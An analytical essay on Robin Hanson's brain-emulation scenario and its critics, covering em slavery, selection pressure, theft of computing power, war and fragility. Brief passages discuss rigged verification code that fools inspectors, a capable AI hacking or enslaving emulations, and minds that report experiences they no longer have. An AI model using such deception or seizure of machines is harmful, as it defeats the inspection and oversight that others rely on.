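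Bradley Hansen, an economic historian, found several mistakes in the summary. Robin Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 per cent of the population of the American South. *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016) gives figures ranging from 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson had also suggested that poor credit markets might explain why southern owners didn't turn their slaves into debtors who worked off a loan. Bradley Hansen replies that historians such as Bonnie Martin and John Clegg have described well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. Those markets lent to slave buyers rather than to slaves, but the correction still makes Hanson's other explanation more likely, that total control was especially productive on plantations. For routine work, at least, that explanation is close to Caplan's view.

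Past numbers of slaves are a poor guide to how many ems would be slaves, because copying removes one of the main limits on slavery. Armies captured most of history's slaves. Owners seldom raised replacements, because a child takes years to become useful and interest rates were usually high. Slave populations therefore tended to shrink between wars. An owner of ems could copy a trained adult almost at once. Hanson accepts that, if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector.

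Hanson thinks the first ems, at least, would be safe. His *Caplan Debate Status* points out that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either murder victims or volunteers who expected decent treatment. He expects them to be volunteers with high incomes at the peak of their careers, which makes slavery from the first day unlikely. But somebody could deceive the volunteers, or attitudes could change once their files existed, and Hanson admits he can't offer much assurance about attitudes.

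For most jobs, Hanson expects debt to serve employers about as well as slavery while harming motivation less. An em that owed money for its training and hardware could still choose its own work. But he also reports that most slavery today is a form of debt bondage, and writes that the harder it is for workers to change jobs, the more they resemble slaves. Many legally free ems would fit that description, because they would owe part of their wages to their clans and have training that suits one team, and a spur would exist for only one task.

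### Would owners choose docile minds?

Caplan also predicts that owners will copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. If they do, Caplan (2016) estimates, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book are wrong. At Hanson's challenge, he checked five random pages of the book in *Hanson's Predictions* and found them 80 per cent wrong. Hanson went through the same objections and counted 63 per cent. He thought half of those came from Caplan's treating ems as almost literally robots, who never disagree with one another and are upset only by disappointing their masters. The exercise shows how much of the book depends on ems not being docile, but it can't test whether they would be, because Caplan assumed they were when he marked the pages.

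Hanson found no data on whether slave buyers valued docility. Buyers did pay more for slaves with artisan skills and for slaves guaranteed not to run away, and the higher price for the guarantee seems to have been at least partly a payment for docility. In personality research, docility belongs to a trait called passivity. Passive people tend to be neurotic, which makes them less productive, but they also tend to be agreeable, which helps in most jobs. But these are tendencies in the general population, and employers would need to find only a few people who were docile, calm and brilliant.

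Hanson accepts that ems may be somewhat more submissive than today's workers, but he doubts that selection would go far enough to remove human personality. He is probably right about complex jobs. A manager who never questions orders will carry out bad ones too, and a very able lawyer is likely to have opinions about how to run a case. Caplan's prediction is more plausible for simple work, where an owner loses little if the worker never has an idea of its own.

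Docility would also make terror less useful. Matt Cederholm, a reader of Caplan's post, asked why employers wouldn't copy people who enjoy serving others. Such ems would work hard without guards or threats, so the better employers became at finding them, the less they would gain by torturing anyone. Docility also affects stability, because terrorised workers have a reason to rebel that contented ones lack. Hanson found in his reading that there were more revolts where owners worked slaves to death. But contented servants might obey a thief or a usurper as readily as their owner.

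### Could the law make such lives acceptable?

The bioethicist James Hughes objected to Hanson's scenario on workers' behalf long before the argument with Caplan. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he called it a "dismal, elitist utopia". They argued about it by email in 2006, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hanson protested that he was forecasting this future, not recommending it. Hughes thought most people would be frightened enough by it to work hard to get uploading banned.

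Hughes pointed out that employers already prefer people who work long hours, stay loyal and never organise. He feared that without laws to stop them, employers would use drugs and implants to perfect such workers, who could end up like drones in a hive. He proposed a limit of 50 working hours a week, a ban on loyalty drugs and chips, and a rule that every em must spend at least 30 per cent of its computing time on unpaid personal pursuits. He also favoured limits on copying.

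Spurs would make the limit on hours hard to apply. A spur that exists for two hours would never reach 50 hours, so the law would have to count the hours of an em and its spurs together. Under the 30 per cent rule, each spur would have to run for about 86 minutes to do an hour's work, which would raise the cost of its labour by 43 per cent. A long-lived em that slept for eight hours a day would have to cut its working day from 12 hours to just under nine.

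Hanson doubted that anyone could enforce rules that greatly raised the price of labour. In his example, an em costs 1 dollar a year to run, the law sets its wage at 100 dollars, and an em named John Smith wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Obeying the law would cost him a million dollars a year. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself for 10,000 dollars, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies presumably wouldn't complain. To catch him, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run ems efficiently. Hanson concluded that such rules would require global governance, and Hughes agreed. But Hughes expected surveillance to become much cheaper, and he thought voters should decide how much of it to accept, as they could with automatic speed cameras.

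Hanson also questioned whom such laws would help. If they raised wages a lot, most of the ems who would otherwise have existed would never be created, and he considers it a real loss when a life worth living is never lived. Hughes replied that only people who already exist have rights.

Laws against slavery would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a slave, unlike John Smith's copies, has a reason to report its owner. An owner could prevent the slave from doing so by keeping the machine it runs on off every network. Giulio Prisco, a futurist who commented on the debate, imagined someone who has a brain scan before death and wakes up chained to a virtual chair that glows white-hot whenever the work slows down. He thought ems would need technical protection like the locks on digital films, and he expected hackers to find ways around it.

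The public may also have little sympathy for ems. The novelist David Brin, another commentator on the debate, said he would listen politely to people who want partial civil rights for dolphins and chimpanzees, but would discuss rights for simulated beings only after "our myriad cyber slaves" had helped to save the Earth and feed every real child. If someone that sympathetic would make ems wait, it is hard to dismiss Caplan's prediction that most voters would leave them unprotected.

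## What competition would select for, and whether anything valuable would survive it

Even if the law protected ems well, they would still compete for hardware, and after enough rounds of copying, the typical em might have little in common with the people originally scanned. In this way, a society could lose most of what made it worth having while its output kept rising.

### Choosing which people to copy

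At first, employers would choose only among people as they already are. Hanson concludes from the traits that make people productive that ems would tend to be married, religious, smart, gritty, extraverted, conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to get up early. He expects poverty to bring their values closer to those of farming societies, with more respect for honour, order and hierarchy and less interest in travel, leisure and variety. Ems would also show off less than we do, because they would be poorer and already know one another's clans well.

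That is a narrower range of people than we are used to, but we could easily recognise them as people. Deeper changes would begin when engineers altered the copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman describes how engineers could make thousands or millions of copies of one em, change each copy's software in a different way to imitate a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and test how well the copies worked. They would then copy the best and delete the rest. Shulman expects most such changes to leave ems impaired or mentally ill, but some might make them more productive.

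Ems that earned barely more than they cost to run couldn't afford to refuse a change that made them more productive. Suppose an em earns $1.10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. Engineers find a tweak that raises output by 20 per cent but drives one copy in twenty mad, so that its work is lost. On average the altered copies still produce 14 per cent more. If competition then brings their average pay back down to $1.10, an unaltered em doing the same job will earn only about 96 cents, which is less than it costs to run, so it must accept the tweak, live on its savings or stop running. An em that had been earning $50 an hour would still earn about $44 and could refuse the tweak.

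Mad ems do bad work, which costs their operators money, so the operators have a reason to reload a backup. But if a tweak makes an em stop caring about its friends without changing its output, no employer has a financial reason to reverse it. Shulman thinks competition could force ems to adopt changes that risk both madness and altered values, and that the eventual population might be one that earlier humans and ems "would have considered utterly devoid of value".

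### An economy with nobody in it

Shulman drew this worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution tends to produce higher and more worthwhile forms of life. He described two ways a society of uploads, his word for ems, could keep growing more sophisticated while losing everything we care about.

In one scenario, ems stay conscious but stop doing anything they enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship for their own sake. Our inclinations for them presumably helped our ancestors survive and have children, or came with another trait that did. But nothing guarantees that they would help an em get copies of itself made. Bostrom thought the fittest way of life might be nonstop, intense, repetitive work.

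The need to impress others might do little to preserve art and humour among ems. On one theory, art and humour spread because they are hard to fake. Only a healthy and clever brain can produce a good song or joke, so a good performance impresses partners and allies. Ems who also had to impress one another might keep singing, but they would probably have easier ways to prove their abilities. An employer deciding whether to hire one more copy could look up how thousands of earlier copies had done the same job, and a joke would add little to that record. Displays can also survive in forms that nobody would miss. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom mentions potlatch ceremonies, at which hosts in some societies of the Pacific Northwest destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

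In Bostrom's other scenario, the ems themselves disappear. An em that needs to do its accounts could rent an arithmetic program instead of using its own brain. It could then hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module to manage its affairs. Each step would save money, and more efficient competitors would gradually replace ems who insisted on doing their own thinking. Eventually, the economy might consist of specialised modules trading services with one another, with no complete mind among them.

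In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this an uninhabited society, a "Disneyland without children" full of technical marvels with nobody to enjoy them. He also points out that we don't normally think a company or a state has experiences beyond those of its members. If the members vanished while the company kept trading, its success would benefit nobody.

Competition would replace whole minds with specialised modules only if the modules were more efficient, which is uncertain. Bostrom accepts that the best way to group abilities might be roughly the human one. A human brain has to keep vision, language and planning together because it can't transfer a finished skill to another brain. Software can do that easily, which would remove the main reason for the present grouping, but splitting up a mind would also add communication overhead.

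The other assumption is that an unconscious system could do the same work as a conscious one at the same or lower cost. A calculator can evidently do arithmetic without feeling anything, but nobody knows whether a system could judge a legal argument or notice that a colleague is upset without feeling anything. If the processes that make a brain conscious also let it cope with unfamiliar problems, competition would preserve consciousness as long as such problems needed solving. Otherwise, competition could remove consciousness without anyone noticing, because an em that had stopped having experiences might still report them.

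### Why selection might not stop at recognisable people

Hanson's ems work hard, but they also fall in love, form clans and take holidays. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, doubts they would stay so human. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), he compares Hanson's scenario to *Star Wars*, where starfighters that can explore galaxies still have human pilots because audiences want to watch people. Alexander suspects Hanson kept his ems human for much the same reason.

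Hanson thinks ems might suppress their sexual desire to save time. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, can already do this, and he expects em employers to use a similar tweak almost immediately. They could then simulate stimulants. The drawbacks of today's drugs are mainly addiction and harm to the body, but an em has no body and its operator can restore it from a backup. Engineers could also limit the effect to certain parts of the brain. A worker whose mind wandered would get a larger simulated dose. Alexander worries most about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. He thinks an employer who controlled this stimulation would have more power than a slave owner, because the em would never want to think about anything except its task.

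Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a search algorithm and its chief executive with business software. Banks run by software replace its shareholders, and it sells its batteries only to firms that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Every step raises profits. Eventually, mines and factories spread everywhere to produce things that no person wants.

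Hanson answered in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had underestimated how useful most of the human mind is. Its parts exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to come mainly from better motivation. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who concentrate only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build alliances, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, who wrote long essays while holding a demanding full-time job. Hanson doubted that drugs to make Alexander forget sex and daydream less would make him much more productive overall.

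The book also assumes that brains are hard to redesign, so inclinations would weaken while large capacities remained. Hanson thinks the most deeply entrenched features would last longest, especially those that support social life, embody shared standards or are common to most mammals. Shared standards are hard for one person to abandon alone. An em that gave up ordinary facial expressions might save a little computing power, but its teammates would find it harder to work with.

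This is a good answer for long-lived ems who manage, negotiate or invent, but a much weaker one for spurs, which Hanson expects to do most of the work. A spur that exists for an hour has no use for office politics or new friendships. Hanson thinks ems may enlarge or shrink particular brain regions. If engineers could switch off a fifth of a spur's brain without spoiling an hour's work, the employer might need about a fifth less hardware. A clan could therefore keep a few complete people as originals and send out billions of reduced copies. The originals would preserve every human capacity, but most of the society's experiences, if it had any, would belong to minds that lacked some of those capacities.

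Hanson and Alexander also disagree about how much such changes would matter. Alexander suggests he might defend his own values at any cost, even while admitting they are provincial and arbitrary. Hanson argues that we should be able to find value in workaholic ems, since most of the people we admire today are workaholics. In his book, he asks readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. But employers would have chosen those residents partly for liking such lives, and might have altered the ones who didn't, so the residents' approval would be weak evidence that nothing important had been lost. Our own approval of the industrial era is open to a similar doubt, although employers cannot yet alter our minds directly.

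### How long brains would stay hard to change

Hanson was defending his picture of the early em era, and he told Alexander he was offering no long-term assurances. In his review of the book, Peter McCluskey found the premises that depend on human-level intelligence being hard to understand the most uncertain. If intelligence became easier to understand, ems might lose whole capacities as well as inclinations.

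The em economy could itself bring about the change. Alexander notes that brain research today faces a practical limit, because it is hard to open a living brain without killing the patient, and an ethical one, because governments forbid many experiments. He thinks an em world would remove both limits. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any that died. If the researchers were kilo-ems, they would have 2,000 subjective years to work on the problem during a two-year em era.

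Competition might strip down emulated minds even if nobody understood the brain. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put the genetic material of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it. They moved samples into fresh tubes at shorter and shorter intervals, so only the molecules that copied themselves fastest kept up. The genes for infecting bacteria were no longer useful, and after 74 transfers the molecules had lost 83 per cent of their original length without anyone having to work out which parts to remove. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares these "monsters" to artificial minds that gain an advantage by ignoring human life and property. He argues that human nature has survived so far partly because of technical limits, including our inability to hand over all our thinking to outside programs.

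Ems could lose a great deal through a series of small changes, even if no single change seemed to remove anything important. A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that an em which did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over an industry. Whoever found the tweak could charge a share of every copy's wages, so many people would look for the next one. After twenty such tweaks, an em would need only about 12 per cent of the processing power it started with.

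Complexity would still slow this down, because tweaks that work separately can fail together, and a one-hour test would miss damage that takes subjective years to appear. Hanson's argument may hold for the first months of an em economy, and perhaps for the year or two he expects the era to last, but it gives much less reason for confidence about a society that survives for decades. If the em economy grew as slowly as Caplan expects, selection would have more time to work.

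### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Selection can also change what a society does with its wealth. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who travel from star to star in small ships called seeds. Seeds grow into colonies, which launch more seeds towards stars further out. Nobody can enforce a claim to a star that no one has reached, so whoever arrives first gets it. After many generations, the only colonists near the frontier are those whose ancestors kept up the highest average speed. Hanson used this effect to predict where colonists would stop, how long they would stay and how many seeds they would launch, without knowing anything about their original values.

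A small difference in speed is enough to decide a race for territory if it repeats at every step. In a hypothetical example, two groups of colonists each take ten years to fly to the next star. The first then spends ten years building new ships, while the second spends eleven because it also builds concert halls. After 20,000 years, the first group has reached 1,000 stars in a line and the second about 950. If both are heading the same way, the second group finds each new star already taken. Shulman describes the likely end of such a race, in which colonists use almost everything they can reach to go faster and leave very little for lives worth living.

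The result depends on a large number of short trips. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that ships that could travel very far would need few generations to spread, so competition would have fewer chances to change the colonists. Hanson's ems would also be unlikely to take part, since he expects even a trip across a city to seem very slow to fast ems. The model is more relevant to whatever society follows them. But if that society inherited its values from ems, the changes the ems went through would affect what it did with the stars.

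Hanson (2008) wrote in a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, that the kind of colonist who wins depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Some colonists might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might prefer to disturb them very little. Without large-scale coordination, the careful colonists cannot stop the others from getting ahead.

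### When a society could resist

The same problem can arise without space travel. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. Its main historical example is farming, which spread because farmers could feed more people from the same land and so tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers, but a band that refused to farm risked losing its territory.

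Assadi gives two reasons to doubt that competitive pressure has ended, even though many people today keep customs that bring no competitive advantage. Most societies now live well above subsistence, so they have resources to spare for such customs. Technology also changes so quickly that a practice that gives an advantage may not have time to spread before conditions change. Neither would protect Hanson's ems much, because they would earn little more than subsistence and their jobs and tools would change very little in a working lifetime.

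Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could ban changes that competition would otherwise reward but might also become a tyranny. Another is an agreement among separate groups to hold back. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside authority to enforce the rules. Em clans might similarly agree not to use tweaks that removed curiosity or affection.

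But a boat in the wrong place is easier to see than a forbidden tweak in a private computer. Ems might offer one another better evidence of honesty than people can. Hanson thinks two ems could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. On the other hand, software built to check an agreement can itself be rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write dishonest code that looked honest, for use in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could pass an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

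The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defence, which would let a group protect itself with few resources and ignore more efficient neighbours. Assadi suggests that hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them before ocean navigation improved. A group of ems might try to compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, then return to the things it valued. But competition could change the group in the meantime, and it might no longer want what it had set out to protect.

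Assadi uses the three conditions to make a rough estimate of the minimum chance of an evolutionary future. It is the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails, times the chance that defence has no strong advantage given both failures. Invented values of 60, 70 and 80 per cent give about 34 per cent. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the process. A 10 per cent chance of extinction first would lower the estimate to about 30 per cent.

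He concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. The formula alone doesn't quite support this. Someone moderately optimistic about all three safeguards, who gave each a 63 per cent chance of existing even if the earlier ones had failed, would get a minimum of only about 5 per cent. But the real chance could be well above the minimum, and ems would be poorer and easier to alter than the people whose history might encourage such optimism.

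Savings could let some ems and biological humans go on living as they like without competing for wages, provided others continue to respect their property. Suppose the economy doubles every month and almost everyone reinvests all their returns, while one group spends a tenth of its returns on music, friendship and other things that earn nothing. After two years, the group's share of the world's wealth has fallen by about four-fifths, but the group is about three million times richer than when it started.

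## War, theft and hacking as routes to self-destruction

Savings protect a group only while nobody can take them. An em that lost its money might have to work harder. Losing its processor would be worse, because the em would stop running and could no longer enjoy anything it owned.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the risks of emulation to whether attackers or defenders usually win in computer security. Peter Eckersley was chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and Anders Sandberg was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their rights to CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work, but more likely to upset the balance of power between states if thieves could easily take those cycles.

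### How stolen computers could pay for more theft

A burglar who steals a thousand computers today can sell them but can't turn them into accomplices. An em that stole them could run a copy of itself on each one. Every copy would have the original's skills and, at first, its aims, and could immediately start looking for more machines.

In the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's interview notes, *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley explains how copying could change who holds power. Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, while a middle-class person who leads well can become powerful. An em in charge of its own copies would need to do much less managing, because the copies would all want the same thing. If it got 1,000 times the resources, it might have 1,000 times the capacity almost immediately.

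Theft spreads if each stolen machine helps to capture, on average, more than one other before its owner recovers it, and dies out if it helps to capture fewer. In a hypothetical example, a thief starts with 100 machines. If each leads to an average of 0.9 more, the thief takes about 1,000 in all before the thefts stop. If each leads to 1.1 more, the hundredth round alone brings in about 1.4 million. Kilo-ems could spend a subjective week on each round and finish all 100 in about 17 hours of clock time.

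The real number would change over time, because thieves would take the badly guarded machines first and every success would warn other owners. Owners could also cut the power to a captured machine, and honest ems running on it would lose little if they had recent backups. But em security guards would need machines that the thieves hadn't reached.

Eckersley and Sandberg call one of their scenarios "The Attacker Always Wins". A reader who mentioned it in *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science fiction forum, thought that matters could get worse if other kinds of AI arrived before ems, because a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave ems easily. Other kinds of AI now look likely to arrive first, and ems might then also depend on AI to defend them.

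Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, sees no threat of large-scale violence from an em. It argues that most people have no wish to hurt others, and that an evil em would be noticed because it would use extraordinary amounts of power and buy suspicious quantities of hardware. Only an em in one of the few largest data centres could avoid being noticed this way, and the foundation says those are under constant watch. This seems reasonable for the early years, when few people could afford to run an em. In Hanson's cities, where up to trillions of ems already use enormous amounts of power, a thief would be much harder to notice, and one who used machines that were already running wouldn't need to buy any hardware.

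### Stealing a mind

Thieves could also steal the ems themselves. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, because a stolen copy could face torture or slavery, reveal secrets, or cost its clan the money it had invested in training. The victim might never find out, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

Cheap labour is an obvious motive for theft. A clan might charge $1.50 an hour for each copy of a lawyer, with $1 covering the cost of running the copy, 40 cents repaying its training and 10 cents going to the lawyer. A thief, with no training to repay, could pay the stolen copies nothing, charge $1.40 and keep 40 cents an hour on each. A million copies would earn the thief $400,000 an hour, or $1.4 million if the computers were stolen too. Honest clans might then stop paying for long training, because thieves could undercut them before the training had paid for itself.

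Selling this work openly would be risky. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copying and to check whom they are dealing with, so a careful client would worry about a lawyer without a record. He also expects mind theft to cause great moral outrage, which should make witnesses more willing to report it. A thief might do better to keep the captives in a closed workshop and sell only what they made.

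A stolen copy's secrets could be worth more than its labour. A rival who had copied a negotiator could try a thousand approaches on a thousand copies, then use the most successful one on the original. A government could do the same with an enemy's general. Some of what the copy knew would soon be out of date, because a kilo-em general would live through almost three subjective years in a calendar day. But the general's character would probably change more slowly, so the thief might still predict how the general would respond to a threat. A state that suspected such a theft would have a reason to act before its enemy could use what it had learned.

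Hanson thinks ems would have many ways to avoid mind theft. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposes a defence in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) that could work even if an attacker had all of an em's code. He suggests changing the code so that the em keeps control of its surroundings and sensations, and nobody can rewind or duplicate it without permission. This would be very expensive with present cryptography. He expects it to become cheap enough for some digital people, but probably never for most.

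An em that earns $1.10 an hour and costs $1 to run couldn't afford protection that raised its running costs by more than 10 per cent. A clan might pay to protect the few originals it copied, but a thief could get the same skills and many of the same secrets by capturing any one of the millions of spurs the clan would send out.

Experience with ordinary data suggests that people often give up security for convenience. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that engineers could build computers that kept data encrypted at every stage, but nobody did, because such systems were less convenient. Cloud servers often received encrypted data and decrypted it for processing. A computer running an em would have to process the em's data constantly, so decrypting it for processing would leave the em exposed to whoever controlled the machine.

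Public pressure can push companies to improve security. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, EFF published scorecards showing which email providers encrypted messages on their way to other providers. Within a year, the share that did so rose from about a third to two-thirds, and engineers at several large companies thanked EFF for helping them make the case. Ems would have far more at stake than email users do, so the companies hosting them might face stronger demands.

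### Would it be safer sooner, and in the open?

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The slow brain-sized model at Fudan University, for example, would need about 1.7 million of the same graphics processors to run at full speed, if the number needed rose in proportion to speed. Hardly anyone could steal that many without attracting attention. If processors were 1,000 times better, a thief would need only about 1,700.

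Delay would matter even without theft. If the price of computing halves every two years, a budget that could run one em today could run about 1,000 in 20 years. An early start would give people those two decades to write laws and improve security while ems were still few and slow. But this assumes the em economy doesn't speed up that growth. If it doubled every month, as Hanson expects, one em could become 1,000 in ten months. The head start also shrinks each year that emulation doesn't arrive, and Eckersley and Sandberg published their advice twelve years ago.

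Rushing to create ems could also add risk. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, warns in *Whole brain emulation* that a more capable form of AI might still follow the first ems. The world would then have to get through two dangerous transitions, which might be riskier in total than if emulation had not come first.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more ems would then exist at the start. If laboratories had already stored scans of 10,000 people when someone worked out how to run one, all 10,000 could soon be running, given enough computers. But if the scanner came last, the first em might have no rivals for months.

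Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that even a single upload could turn into a vast population of very fast thinkers, which would make one person's character enormously important. For this reason, *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) urges great care in choosing the first person to upload. One of Eckersley's worries was that people with sociopathic traits would gain power through emulation. Such a person would find it harder to dominate if the first generation of emulations were large and varied.

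The advice about scanning can conflict with the advice about timing. If scans are stored until neuroscientists understand the brain well enough to emulate it, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so the ems might arrive all at once on fast machines. The stored scans would also be tempting to steal. Brain mapping seems to be ahead of understanding at present, as the complete map of the fly's nervous system shows, but nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain in enough detail for later emulation.

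Eckersley and Sandberg argue that whether to publish emulation technology depends on computer security. They think openness makes emulation safer if owners can keep their machines secure, presumably because many groups can then acquire the technology at about the same time and none gets a long lead. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anybody who stole processors would also have the software to fill them with copies. They tentatively favour open science and free software because they see some reason to think that computers can be made secure. A laboratory could, however, publish the program that runs ems and keep every brain file private.

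### Why Hanson's forecast on war is mixed

Even with better security, ems would still have some reasons to fight. Hanson expects ems' poverty to make war more likely and their greater age to make it less likely. He also expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars but more big ones.

Poverty would leave ems little time to settle disputes over things they needed. If electricity ran short, a group without savings might soon have to choose between pausing its members and seizing someone else's power supply. Eckersley adds that competition among ems could favour aggressive personalities, which would make such a choice more dangerous.

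Hanson expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement, form stronger attachments and commit fewer crimes. This is better evidence about crime than about war, because the people who start wars are often already old. The emperor Franz Joseph was 83 when Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in 1914.

The size of the cities may matter more to the society's survival than the average age. If a thousand towns fight a hundred small wars, and each war ruins two towns, at least 800 towns survive. If everyone lives in four equal cities, a single war between two of them endangers half the population.

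Backups could also make it easier for governments to find volunteers to fight, since an em killed in battle might lose only a few minutes of memory. Hanson thinks ems would still fear war's destruction, even if they need not fear death. If a war destroyed half of all computers, half the ems would have to stop running, or all of them would have to run at about half speed, even if every file survived.

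Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that groups of ems with reason to fear one another might have an incentive to attack first, and that the attacks might escalate unexpectedly. Shulman also considers a first strike by a group of copies.

In a simple example, two cities want only to survive. If neither attacks, both survive. If one attacks, it has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and its victim has a 20 per cent chance. A city improves its odds by attacking if it thinks the other is more than 25 per cent likely to attack. If surprise mattered less, so that the chances were 55 and 45 per cent, that threshold would be about 82 per cent. Poor computer security therefore makes both theft and war more likely, because an attacker who can seize a rival's machines by surprise has more to gain from moving first.

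Speed might leave less time for second thoughts. According to an article from the Indian think tank ORF (2026), digitised decision-makers in military systems would increase the risk of escalation, because they could act faster than humans and because identical minds running in several places would make it hard to tell who was responsible. But speed could also help in a crisis. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive, kilo-em commanders would have about three subjective weeks to check the warning and talk to the other side. They would have much less time to respond to an attack through the network. Biological leaders would find it hardest to keep up, because a ten-minute call between two presidents would last a week for the kilo-ems awaiting orders.

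### When upgrades end rough equality

Rival ems may not stay evenly matched, because software is easier to upgrade than a body and some ems could gain better memories or quicker judgement long before others. Human moral habits may be badly suited to such gaps. People cooperate fairly well with others of roughly equal power, who can return a favour or take revenge, but much stronger groups have often conquered, enslaved or ignored weaker ones. Ems would start with the same habits and might face larger differences in ability than any human society has known.

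Ems could try to keep everyone's abilities similar, but inspectors would have to find private upgrades as well as hidden copies. They could also alter their own morals to suit an unequal society, which would require engineers to change values without damaging them. This problem is much like giving an AI good values, and ems would have to solve it before the gaps in ability became dangerous. Or they could put strict controls on the strongest ems, if anyone was still strong enough to enforce those controls.

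If engineers find only a limited set of useful tweaks, as Hanson assumes, differences in ability would stay limited for a time, but ems could still differ in speed. He expects em speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart and to form a class system, with the faster ems on top. An em two levels above another would run 64 times as fast, so it would wait over an hour of its own time for an answer that took the slower em a minute.

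Upgrades might spread quickly, since an inventor could earn more by selling an upgrade to every clan. But a group with military ambitions would have a reason to keep a good upgrade secret. If its members were kilo-ems, one calendar week would give them about 19 subjective years to use their advantage.

### Many backups, few cities

A single em would be very hard to destroy. It couldn't catch a biological disease, and a kilo-em that archived itself every five subjective minutes would save a copy every 0.3 seconds of real time. Sending a complete copy to another city that often would take enormous network capacity, so its distant backups would probably be older. If a fire destroyed the local copies, the em could still be restored from a distant backup and might lose only a few subjective days.

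Extra copies help most when they are unlikely to be lost together. If an em keeps copies in three cities, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that destroys all three cities raises the total risk about a thousandfold. A fourth copy in another city exposed to the same war would make almost no difference to that risk, and it would give thieves another copy to steal.

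Hanson's em cities would put many lives at risk at once. Cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume, so a large enough failure of the cooling system could force millions or billions of ems to stop. Hanson also expects em buildings to be less resistant to earthquakes than ours. Residents couldn't quickly move their computers out of danger.

Ems might also share mental weaknesses. If a trillion ems belonged to 1,000 equal clans, each clan would have a billion members copied from the same brain. Irish farmers in the 1840s relied heavily on a potato variety grown from cuttings, so the plants were nearly identical, and a disease that could kill one could kill almost all of them. A clan could be similarly vulnerable to a flaw in the software that ran its members, or to a lie that the original person was especially likely to believe. An enemy with a stolen copy could test versions of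 the lie on it until one worked, then tell that version to the whole clan. Subjective years of different experience would make some members harder to fool, but newly made spurs would have had no time to diverge.

Copying would also make recovery much easier. One surviving file from each of 1,000 clans would be enough to rebuild a population of a trillion in about 30 doublings, if somebody could supply the computers and power. A well-hidden vault of these files could therefore save the society after a war that destroyed every city, but whoever controlled the vault could decide which clans came back.

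## Why a small risk per generation becomes a large risk per year

Most biological humans would have no backups to restore after a war, and even in peacetime they would depend on what they owned. Since ordinary humans owned everything at the start, Hanson thinks they could, as a group, keep a good deal of land, shares, bonds and patents. He hopes ems would let them do so, based on his comparison of humans with pensioners.

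### Why people don't rob pensioners

In his book, which Caplan quotes, Hanson argues that robbing retirees would threaten the legal, financial and political systems that everyone else relies on. Many people today also have close ties to a retiree, and workers expect to retire themselves. Ems wouldn't expect to become human, but Hanson points out that retired ems would be vulnerable in much the same ways. If humans and retired ems used the same courts and banks, an em who helped break the rules protecting humans would weaken the rules protecting its own retirement.

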